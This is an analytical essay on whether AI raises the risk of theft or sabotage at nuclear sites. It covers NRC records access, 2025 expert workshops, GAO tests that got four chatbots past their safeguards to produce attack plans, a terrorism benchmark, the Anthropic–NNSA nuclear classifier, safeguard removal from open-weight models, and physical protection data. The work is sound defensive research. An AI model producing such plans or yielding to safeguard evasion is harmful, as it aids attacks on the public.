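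Nuclear plants use AI to save time searching for documents. Managers at Diablo Canyon, the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, estimate that their staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on these searches. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations announced NIVA, an AI assistant for commercial nuclear plants across the US. It combines models trained on public NRC records with the industry's own operating records, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the launch followed a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors.

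Only plants that belong to the industry organisations can use NIVA. But the FERMI models are open source, so anyone can download the search component and use it on the public records.

The NRC is moving in the same direction. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes a staff chatbot, launched in August 2025, that answers questions from the agency's documents. The NRC is also making its records easier for outside software to read. Flanders and Sall (2025), in *NRC's AI Journey*, listed curated data sets for public use and an interface that lets programs search the full text of records. The interface does make the agency more transparent, as the NRC's *Unlocking ADAMS* page says, because a journalist can now look for a pattern of neglected repairs across the whole reactor fleet. But it is hard for a regulator to make that search easier without also making other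 searches easier, including ones that could help an attacker.

### What the 2025 workshops concluded

In 2025 two organisations asked specialists how far such abilities would help an attacker: the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental research organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarises two online meetings, in July and October, between AI industry representatives and international nuclear security experts, along with separate consultations. Lackner is a former IAEA nuclear security officer and Kara is an AI safety researcher.

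The organisers considered only the theft of Category I material and sabotage severe enough to harm people outside a site. They excluded radioactive sources and weaknesses in AI systems that plants install. They asked what a general-purpose model, or an agent built on one, could do for a malicious person.

Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: selecting a target, planning the attack and acquiring the necessary skills, and carrying it out. Participants generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two, because they depend on gathering and processing information. They thought AI was more likely to help an attacker find a weak target, and find it sooner, than to create new kinds of attack. AI would help less with execution, because someone would probably still need to physically enter the highest-risk sites.

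The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* presents a similar view, calling AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. It adds that the nuclear industry's openness may have carried less risk when people had to ask for documents and combine them by hand.

These findings are expert judgement, not measurement. The workshops did not compare people who had AI with people who had only a search engine, and neither publication quantifies the uplift. The Forum calls its list of worrying capabilities preliminary. It also says better evidence is hard to get because AI developers don't have access to the sensitive information needed to check a model's answers about a real site. Nuclear specialists may have that information, but Lackner and Kara found that few of them also understand current AI models.

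Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility for reducing the risk will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. That conclusion suits AI companies, and the Forum funded the workshops, but there is a good reason for it regardless of the funding. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so a malicious user can disable its safeguards, and a plant can't rely on AI companies to block every dangerous question.

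### How much the public record helps an attacker

Some experts at the workshops doubted that AI had changed much. Software could search large collections of text long before the latest models, and the FERMI models are a search tool. A state intelligence service, or a group with trained engineers, could have studied the public record years ago. The change is greater for people without such skills. Lackner and Kara think the material was too vast and technical for most human adversaries to use unaided, and that AI could significantly increase the abilities of even a less capable group. If they are right, AI gives the most help to the groups most likely to fail at the later steps.

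The absence of security plans from the database is a stronger objection. Diablo Canyon alone holds about 2 billion pages of documents, nearly 40 times as many as the NRC's entire digital collection. Many of those pages are surely duplicates or routine forms, but the difference suggests how much of what an operator knows about a plant never becomes public. An outsider may be able to infer part of what is missing, but can't easily check whether the inference is right or current. But keeping out formally protected information has not always been enough. In 2001 and again in 2004, the NRC found documents in its public collection that it thought could help terrorists.

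AI models also make errors. Atomic Canyon built its own models because the commercial ones it tried struggled with nuclear jargon. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, published *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which criticizes AI companies' influence on nuclear regulation and proposals to write licensing documents with language models. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further, arguing that even minute errors could compromise safety.

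Errors matter more as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conclusion depends on ten inferences and that each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be right only about 35 percent of the time. If each is right 99 percent of the time, all ten will be right about 90 percent of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make an unreliable assistant useful, which is why old examples of AI mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

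AI can handle long, technical nuclear documents, and by 2026 AI agents were completing long tasks in the nuclear field. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, also credits AI with shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

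However, the Energy Department's team began with a complete safety analysis, and NRC officials say that subject experts always check what their AI tools produce. An attacker would begin with an incomplete public record and might have nobody able to spot the AI's mistakes. A rough shortlist of targets can be useful even if some of it is wrong, but a detailed plan may fail because of a single false assumption. This fits the experts' view that AI helps with target selection, but gives some reason to doubt that it helps as much with planning.

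The first premise is partly true. AI makes public engineering records much easier to search and understand, mainly for people who previously lacked the skill to use them. It doesn't supply the guard plans, and nobody has publicly measured how much it would improve an attacker's plan.

### What regulators could do, and what it would cost

The most obvious remedy is to publish less, but the law limits how far the NRC can go because Congress did not widen the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act after 2001. Staff must review each requested record line by line and release whatever no exemption covers. Reyes also warned that strict controls on engineering information could make plants less safe if the people who run them shared less with each other.

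Withholding nuclear documents has already limited public scrutiny. In *Senseless Deprivation*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of keeping hundreds of fire protection documents from the public, although the plants' owners had not asked for this and the agency had not reviewed the documents for sensitive content. The group supports withholding information that would help saboteurs, but objects that the secrecy also hid how well plants were meeting safety rules. The Project On Government Oversight, which had investigated security at nuclear plants since the mid-1990s, opposed the NRC's plan to widen the category of Safeguards Information (POGO, 2005).

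Worries about AI could easily become an excuse for secrecy that has other causes. According to VKTR, documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR show that the Energy Department rewrote its reactor safety rules and shared them with developers but not with the public. The NRC has also adopted a rule that lets companies reuse Energy and Defense Department data in licence applications. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports objections that classified restrictions on this data could weaken civilian oversight, though the NRC insists that its reviews will remain independent.

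Publishing less also has no effect on the copies people already have. People have been able to download the NRC's records for more than 25 years, and at least one company has processed the whole digital collection. Even if the agency strictly screened every new document from tomorrow, the screening would affect only a few percent of the collection each year. Removing an old document may still stop a casual reader, and its contents become less useful as a plant changes.

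A narrower remedy is to check, before releasing a document, what it would reveal when combined with records that are already public. A regulator could give an AI system the public records, see what sensitive conclusions it reaches, then add the new document and see whether those conclusions change. This would catch combinations that a human reviewer would miss. It also fits existing law better than broad limits on publication, because courts have let agencies withhold a new item on the ground that it would reveal something sensitive when combined with other information.

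The test's results would amount to a list of sensitive conclusions, so the regulator would have to protect them at least as carefully as the documents. A document that passes this year might fail against a better model next year, when it is already online. The regulator would also have to withhold whichever document first revealed something sensitive when combined with earlier ones, even if it were a safety finding of great public interest and the earlier ones were trivial. Removing a detail instead of withholding the whole document could reduce this problem, but with several hundred releases a day that would take a lot of staff time.

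Tiered access lets some people see what the general public can't. The NRC already does this with Safeguards Information. An outsider, such as a campaigner taking part in a licensing case, can see it after showing a need to know and passing background checks. They normally read it on NRC property under direct observation and may not copy it without approval. A lighter version could suit less sensitive records. For instance, anyone could open single documents, but users would have to register before downloading them in bulk. The requirement would then fall mainly on bulk downloads, which carry more risk because aggregation benefits from large collections.

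Even registration would discourage some legitimate users. Stricter tiers would be worse, because a watchdog who has seen proof of a problem but can't publish it has to ask the public to trust the claim. Patient attackers could also collect open documents one by one, and existing copies would remain outside the system.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers remove certain information from models or use filters to flag suspicious requests, but it notes that removal is still unproven. For facts already in circulation, Reyes proposed in 2004 that the site's security be reassessed on the assumption that an attacker knows them, and changed if necessary. Of all these remedies, only Reyes's works just as well against someone who downloaded the documents years ago.

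## Tests of AI help for attackers, and what model safeguards hold back

The specialists at the 2025 workshops judged how much AI would help an attacker but did not test it. In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, got attack plans from all four of the widely used chatbots they tried: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. None of the plans concerned a nuclear site, so the results are only indirect evidence about nuclear security.

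### The covert tests of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and did not tell the companies. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past the safeguards each time, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

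GAO checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. It withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

The plans also contained mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). One proposed the wrong date for its intended event, and others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators modified some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They stressed that they had assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

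The tests show that safeguards on the versions available in spring 2026 could fail, because one success is enough to establish this. They show much less about how often safeguards fail. If the investigators had only an even chance of succeeding with each chatbot, they would still have succeeded with all four one time in sixteen. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the chatbots.

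Some safeguards acted too late to keep the information from the user. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, although the investigators couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or faults. Late detection can still help if someone acts on it before an attack, but this doesn't always happen. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* describes a 2026 school shooting in Canada in which eight people died. Months earlier, OpenAI's safety team had received a warning about the attacker's ChatGPT conversations. The company did not inform the police because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack.

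### What the companies disputed

Anthropic's main objection was that the tests did not measure uplift because the investigators had no comparison group (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

That reply fits poorly with how the office presented its findings. In its summary, the office acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but adds that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Nobody timed a similar team working without AI, so "weeks or months" isn't a result of the tests, though it may well be a reasonable estimate by experienced investigators.

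Suppose, for example, that 20 teams plan with AI and specialists judge 12 of the plans workable. AI has added very little if 11 of 20 similar teams without it also produce workable plans, but a great deal if only two do. The GAO tests had no comparison group like the teams without AI.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, their outside research and their later analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew partly on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO referred OpenAI to further details in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

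GAO's answer is sufficient on whether ChatGPT's safeguards held. OpenAI's objection is important for judging what a novice could do, because a professional investigator can fill a gap or discard a bad suggestion that a novice would accept. However, a novice might also have far longer than 12 hours, which would make success more likely.

OpenAI later reran the prompts behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that the newer model refused the prompts that had led to them. This is some evidence of improvement, but the test covers only those old prompts and can't show how a person would respond to a refusal.

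If the three responses that broke OpenAI's rules came from the set of 325, they made up less than 1% of it. The investigators still got what they wanted. This may be partly because answers that a company finds acceptable one at a time can add up to something harmful.

### What the tests imply for a guarded nuclear site

Barriers are the main reason a thief fails at a store of Category I material, so a plan that overlooks one fails at the most important step. At an ordinary building, the same oversight may be a small mistake that a visitor would notice.

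Some of the errors will probably disappear as models improve. A better model should be able to check a date against a calendar, for example. But it can't look up unpublished facts, and detailed information about how an American reactor or materials store is protected normally isn't public. The model could make a good guess, but the attacker would need some way to check it. GAO's investigators checked their plans partly by visiting the sites. An attacker who tried this at a nuclear site would have to get close to people whose job is to notice such visits.

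The tests provide evidence about the planning step in the earlier four-step example. They make it more plausible that AI could substantially raise the chance of successful planning, perhaps even by as much as the invented rise from 0.2 to 0.8. They provide hardly any evidence about defeating protection, and no reason to raise the example's 0.01 chance of getting past strong protection.

The results apply more readily to radioactive sources kept in places open to the public, which are more like ordinary buildings than stores of weapons material. However, if the National Academies are right that attacks with such sources need only modest knowledge, a chatbot would help an attacker less.

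### A benchmark of terrorist questions

A second set of tests covered many more models in less depth. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, launched a benchmark in July 2026. The group put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist cases to 27 models (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up.

The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and another 15 percent of the time they began by refusing but then supplied the content. The organisation judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search. If the outright refusals gave no help, roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses gave such help.

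Tech Against Terrorism measured this help, which it calls "uplift", by comparing the text of a response with what a searcher could easily find. It didn't measure what people could do with the answers. The comparison is more informative than a count of refusals, and it partly supplies the baseline that the GAO tests lacked. But a determined attacker isn't limited to what is easy to find, and someone without the right skills may be unable to use even a very good answer.

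LBC reports that the prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives no separate result for nuclear or radiological questions. The overall figure is a poor substitute because refusal rates differed widely between topics, from around 80 percent for explosives to about a third for some other kinds of weapon. Tech Against Terrorism also complains that governments' security reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. If so, developers have probably worked harder on questions about nuclear weapons than on most of the benchmark, and the average would overstate how readily models answer them. A question about getting into a building that holds plutonium is more like the neglected part of the benchmark.

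The second edition, in October, tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them. Of those 134, 81 gave complete answers, 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* identifies the two that passed as Anthropic models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed, which matches the 81 that gave complete answers. UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models* also included the 51 that gave some useful advice.

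The number of models that "failed" depends heavily on where the organisation set the pass mark. A model that gave partial advice once in 627 questions would fail, and so would one that answers every question, even though the first gives much less help.

The GAO tests suggest another limit of the benchmark. In July the four big chatbots all scored well on its safety index, between 83 and 98 out of 100, only months after GAO investigators had obtained attack information from all four products. The differences between the scores mean little, because Tech Against Terrorism tested Claude in a more advanced paid version and the others on their lightest settings. The GAO investigators may have used different versions, but a single question with no follow-up is also probably a poor guide to what happens when a skilled person spends hours on a task. Tech Against Terrorism regards its first results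 as a minimum, because it asked only single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of the 151 ways of using AI that it had identified.

The organisation has also counted over 30 publicly reported cases in which extremists or mass attackers got practical help from AI, and it links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The cases show that violent people use chatbots, but not that the attacks would have failed or killed fewer people without that help.

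### What developers have learned about nuclear misuse

Developers usually report their own safety tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. This practice works poorly for tests of nuclear weapons knowledge, because publishing a convincing test would reveal some of that knowledge, and much of the information needed to judge a model's answers is secret.

Anthropic has therefore relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude models in a secure environment, playing malicious users to see what the models would reveal. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, the company did not publish the results, and the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it. OpenAI instead used only unclassified information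 in the nuclear and radiological tests of its deep research tool, and the tool's 2025 system card acknowledged that this limited what the company could assess.

Testers who know the secrets can't report what they find, so outsiders have to rely on tests by people who don't know them. Good scores on those tests would show that a model has absorbed textbook nuclear science, but not whether it could help with the parts that textbooks leave out.

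Neither kind is a controlled trial of nuclear uplift, in which researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. A government may have run such a trial in secret. A public trial could test the planning part of the problem without using any nuclear information. Researchers could invent a museum, write several thousand pages of permits, newsletters and maintenance records for it, and ask both groups to work out how it protects its most valuable exhibit. Specialists could then score the answers without knowing which group wrote them. This would be only a stand-in, but it would test the claim about aggregation much more directly than an exam in nuclear physics would.

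Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases of actual misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, none of which is nuclear misuse: hacking and other cyber operations, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another).

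The absence of nuclear cases from those Anthropic has published is weak evidence that nuclear plotters aren't using AI. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. It can report only what it detects on its own service, and it might have good reasons to hand a nuclear case to the authorities without publishing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group a year worldwide makes serious use of AI in a nuclear plot. There is a one in five chance that it uses Claude, a one in two chance that Anthropic notices, and a one in two chance that Anthropic publishes the case. A report covering nine months would then contain 0.0375 such cases on average, so there would be about a 96 percent chance of finding none. That chance would be 100 percent if there were no nuclear plots at all, so a reader who sees no cases learns almost nothing about whether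 there is one such plot a year or none.

The cases Anthropic did publish are more informative about cybercrime. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while humans set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. This is strong evidence that AI can replace scarce expertise, but weaker evidence about nuclear theft, because nearly every step in those operations took place on a computer, and an AI agent can't physically remove material from a vault.

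### The nuclear classifier

In 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to find conversations about developing nuclear weapons. A classifier sorts items into categories, as a spam filter does with email. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs meant to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification that let it share the contents with Anthropic, so the list presumably leaves out some of the agency's most sensitive information.

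Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA or see the agency's secrets, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA examples. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

About 73 percent of the test prompts must have been concerning. The classifier raised no false alarms, so its only errors were concerning prompts it missed. The missed prompts were 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73.

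Anthropic says only that there were "hundreds" of prompts. An assumed total of 290 reproduces all three percentages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 201 | 11 | 212 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| All prompts | 201 | 89 | 290 |

A perfect score on only about 80 harmless prompts is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have a nearly even chance of making no mistakes on 78 of them, and one that wrongly flagged 4 percent would have about one chance in 24. By the usual 95 percent standard, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to roughly 4 percent.

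The difference between a false-alarm rate of zero and one of 1 percent is large in practice, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear matters has an innocent reason. For every million harmless conversations, a 1 percent rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error.

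The overall accuracy figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A useless classifier that labelled everything harmless would score 27 percent on this test, but nearly 100 percent on real traffic, where concerning conversations are extremely rare.

Anthropic inferred from the test that the classifier was unlikely to flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. When the company ran it on a portion of real Claude traffic, it raised some false alarms. Events in the Middle East had made nuclear weapons a common subject, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic did not say how many false alarms there were.

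The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. It flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own testers sent Claude as part of their routine work. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because the testers did not know about the classifier. However, Anthropic did not report how many prompts the classifier missed, or whether the published percentages came from new prompts or from ones already used to refine the system. Reusing prompts would inflate the percentages.

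Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more basic criticism in an interview with *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA had probed a model never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result might show only that the model lacked the data, not that the probing was thorough. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is preparation for risks that future models may pose, and that the classifier is an example.

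The reply is reasonable about timing, since it makes sense to build a filter before a model knows anything dangerous, and building one too early does little harm. But it doesn't answer Khlaaf's point about thoroughness. If the NNSA's testers never saw a model give real help with a weapon, they had to predict what such help would look like, and nobody outside the project can judge how well they did. Policymakers could mistake a 96 percent score on an easy test for that level of protection.

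The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one has less effect. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes "any single protection can be defeated". Nuclear sites use the same approach, known as defence in depth. The GAO investigators still got past whatever safeguards each company had in place.

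### The questions a weapons filter is not looking for

Anthropic and the NNSA designed their classifier to recognise nuclear weapons development. That makes sense for an agency worried about proliferation, but it covers only one part of nuclear security. Someone planning to sabotage a reactor doesn't need to know how a weapon works, and someone planning to steal nuclear material doesn't need to before the theft succeeds.

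Such people's questions to a chatbot would mostly concern engineering, public records, transport or building security. A filter trained to treat nuclear energy as a harmless subject should classify a question about a reactor's licensing documents as harmless, and it will nearly always be right. A question about a radioactive source used in cancer treatment will look like a question about medicine. Other safeguards, such as general rules against helping to plan violence, might still catch a malicious user, but GAO's investigators defeated safeguards of that kind.

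The best-documented nuclear safeguard, the classifier, restricts knowledge needed after a theft, and Bunn and Wier considered getting that knowledge the smaller obstacle. But the workshop participants worried most about help with choosing a target and planning, which comes before the theft.

Extending the filter to cover site security would be hard. The NNSA could describe weapons development in a list of warning signs because very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with it. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask about nuclear sites. Plant engineers use AI to search licensing records every day, and residents, journalists and campaigners preparing for a hearing can do the same. A filter sensitive enough to stop a careful attacker would also obstruct many of these people.

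Developers could reduce this problem by looking at a user's behaviour over time. One question about a reactor's cooling system is no cause for concern, but a long series of questions about access to several sites might deserve human review. Anthropic's summaries of several conversations already work somewhat like this, but the company used them to clear innocent users, and they cover only conversations that its classifier has flagged. Wider monitoring would mean that a private company watched people because they were interested in nuclear safety.

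### Models without safeguards

Filters and monitoring of this kind work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. With an open-weight model, the user controls the computer and can leave out the filter, and no company sees the conversation. A downloaded model keeps its built-in refusals, but people with technical skill can remove them.

Tech Against Terrorism measured the effect of removing model safeguards. In July two altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of its requests. In October all 13 altered models in the test failed. Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests* reports that one open-weight model scored 97 out of 100 before someone altered it and about 3 afterwards. This comparison is especially informative because the underlying model was the same. The score of 97 showed that the developer had trained the model well to refuse, but not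 how it would respond after someone altered it to stop refusing.

In *Guardrails Under Test*, the director of the benchmark distinguishes between a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, and its safeguards, which determine how much of that help it does give. Without safeguards, only capability limits the help, so a small altered model that runs on a phone may answer every question but get many of the answers wrong. The danger grows as downloadable models become more capable.

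The article concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model, which would make a release potentially irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a chatbot it hosts can add a filter the same day, but it can't do anything about the copies people have already made of an open-weight model.

According to Yeni Şafak, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. A self-described Nazi had given a persona to a model without safeguards and begun charging for access. But companies have no record of how people privately use downloaded models, so the lack of evidence is even less reassuring here than in Anthropic's misuse report.

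The organisation found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on one hosting site. It wants developers to test, before release, how well a model's safeguards survive attempts to remove them, and wants companies to keep altered models that fail independent tests out of search results and app stores. The hosting site warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the United States and EU members allow export controls on technologies that could empower terrorists, but that no government is publicly known to have applied them to an AI model. Such controls could slow the spread of future models but would not retrieve existing copies.

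Tech Against Terrorism also recommends that developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a model lacks it even when its safeguards are gone. This could work fairly well for the details of weapons design, which are rare in ordinary text. It would do much less for site security, because anyone can download the NRC's public records and ask a model to explain them, even if they weren't in its training data. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the model's general ability to read and reason about technical documents, which is the reason people want the model.

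## Why physical barriers and access controls remain the core defence

Nobody can count on model safeguards to keep a determined person from getting help with a plan, so it matters how much a better plan would help an attacker at the site. The second premise of the argument that AI shifts the advantage towards attackers is that a lack of information was a real obstacle. Mock attacks at well-guarded sites provide fairly direct evidence on this, because the American inspectors who stage them plan with far better information than the public record contains.

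### Detection, delay and response

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* lists three functions of a physical protection system: detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor or a guard picks up something unusual and ends when someone has established the cause, so an alarm that nobody checks doesn't count as detection. Delay is the time that barriers and locks add to the attackers' task. Response means reaching the attackers before they finish and stopping them or making them give up.

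Barriers, alarms and guards are each of little use alone. A thief can take as long as necessary to get through a thick wall if no alarm sounds, and guards who respond to an alarm will arrive too late if no barrier slows the thief. Security engineers therefore follow a rule of timely detection, under which an alarm counts only if the guards can arrive before the attacker finishes. Under this rule, only the delay that remains after the alarm helps the guards.

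Suppose that when the alarm sounds, the guards need 300 seconds to arrive and the attacker needs 480 seconds to get through the remaining barriers. These figures, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented.

| Case | Delay left after the alarm | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 480 seconds | 300 seconds | Guards arrive 180 seconds before the attacker would finish |
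| Better planning saves 80 seconds | 400 seconds | 300 seconds | Guards arrive 100 seconds before |
| Better planning saves 200 seconds | 280 seconds | 300 seconds | Attacker finishes 20 seconds before the guards arrive |
| The same plan, but the operator adds 120 seconds of barrier | 400 seconds | 300 seconds | Guards arrive 100 seconds before |

A better plan that cuts the delay to 400 seconds gains the attacker nothing, but one that cuts it below 300 seconds succeeds. The operator can reverse that result by adding barriers to bring the delay back above 300 seconds, without knowing how the attacker improved the plan.

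Real response times vary, which makes the threshold less sharp. If the guards take anywhere from 240 to 360 seconds, with all times in that range equally likely, they always arrive in time when 400 seconds of delay remain, three times in four when 330 remain, and one time in three when 280 remain. A well-informed attacker is therefore a bigger problem for a site with a thin margin than for one with a wide margin, even if both would pass a test on an average day.

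How long barriers need to delay an attacker depends on the guards' response and the attacker's goal. According to the IAEA's guide to physical protection, an operator can make up for a short delay with a rapid and effective response. A saboteur has finished once the equipment is destroyed, but a thief still has to leave with the material, which gives the guards a second chance to step in.

### What an attacker gains by avoiding a sensor

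The timing example assumed the alarm would sound. Suppose instead that one sensor has a 0.9 probability of detecting an intruder and a second, independent sensor has a 0.8 probability, both early enough for the guards to arrive in time, and that the guards win 90 percent of encounters. The chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.98. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a chance of about 0.88 of stopping the attack.

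If better information lets the attacker avoid the first sensor, only the second is left, and protection falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The attacker's chance of success rises from 12 percent to 28 percent. The information helps the attacker immediately, without first having to reach a threshold. This kind of link between planning and protection also made a large difference in the earlier four-step example.

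The operator can cancel the gain by putting an equally good sensor on the route that avoided the first one, which brings protection back to 0.88. Against a well-informed attacker, covering every approach reasonably well is better than covering only the most likely one very well. The IAEA therefore recommends that evaluators check whether protection works on all the paths an attacker might take.

Adding sensors can raise protection only to 0.9, though, because even with perfect detection the guards would still lose one encounter in ten. To raise it further, the operator needs more guards, better training or stronger positions, and an attacker can't remove any of these just by reading about them.

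### The attacker that American rules assume

An operator can't decide how much delay is enough without knowing who might attack. The design basis threat, part of the NRC's regulations since 1979, specifies the attacker to plan for. Its public wording is in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, which is online in the eCFR.

The NRC rule describes dedicated attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and have "sufficient knowledge to identify specific equipment or locations necessary for a successful attack". They may have help from a knowledgeable insider who either takes part or only passes on information. The rule uses the same wording for sabotage and for the theft of weapons-usable material. It separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs and cyberattack. The NRC does not publish its detailed guidance on applying the rule to reactors.

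Under the rule, sites must therefore already defend against attackers who know much of what AI could tell them. A language model might infer from public engineering records which equipment matters to safety, but sites must already assume that attackers know this and that an employee may be telling them things that no public record contains. A site whose protection would fail once outsiders understood its layout was already not meeting the rule.

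The NRC supplemented the design basis threat through orders after the September 11 attacks. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that a later revision covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air. The NRC could revise the threat again to account for AI. It would probably have little to add about attackers' knowledge and more to consider about new equipment.

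All this concerns what sites are supposed to withstand. Whether they can is a separate matter.

### What mock attacks have found

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking team uses simulated weapons to try to defeat a site's real guards. The NRC has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each site has one every three years.

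The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the site, studied its security procedures and past inspection reports, and tried out attacks on a model of the plant. They then designed scenarios to test possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. At a power plant, the mock attackers tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the used fuel. At plants that handle Category I material, the exercises also tested protection against theft.

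The NRC completed 33 exercises that year:

| Result | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The site carried out its protective strategy successfully |
| Marginal | 1 | The guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first |
| Ineffective | 2 | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively |

From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises in all, and never more than two in a year.

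These results are the best public evidence on the second premise. The people who planned the attacks had walked round the site and read its procedures, so they knew more than any AI system could extract from published documents. The defenders still succeeded in about nine exercises out of ten, so attackers' ignorance can't have been the main thing protecting these sites.

Two failures in 33 exercises are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. The guards also know that an exercise is coming, because inspectors visit beforehand and the plant has to supply a second guard force for the day. This probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. But an exercise rated ineffective doesn't mean that a real attack would have released radiation, since the rating covers the guards' strategy and not the final outcome.

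The earlier four-step example gave an attacker one chance in a hundred of defeating strong protection. Two failures in 33 is about six in a hundred, which suggests that the invented figure was too low. But six in a hundred applies to a team with military skills, suitable weapons and inspectors' knowledge of the site. Such a group would be rare, and that rarity should lower the chance given to the step for people and means.

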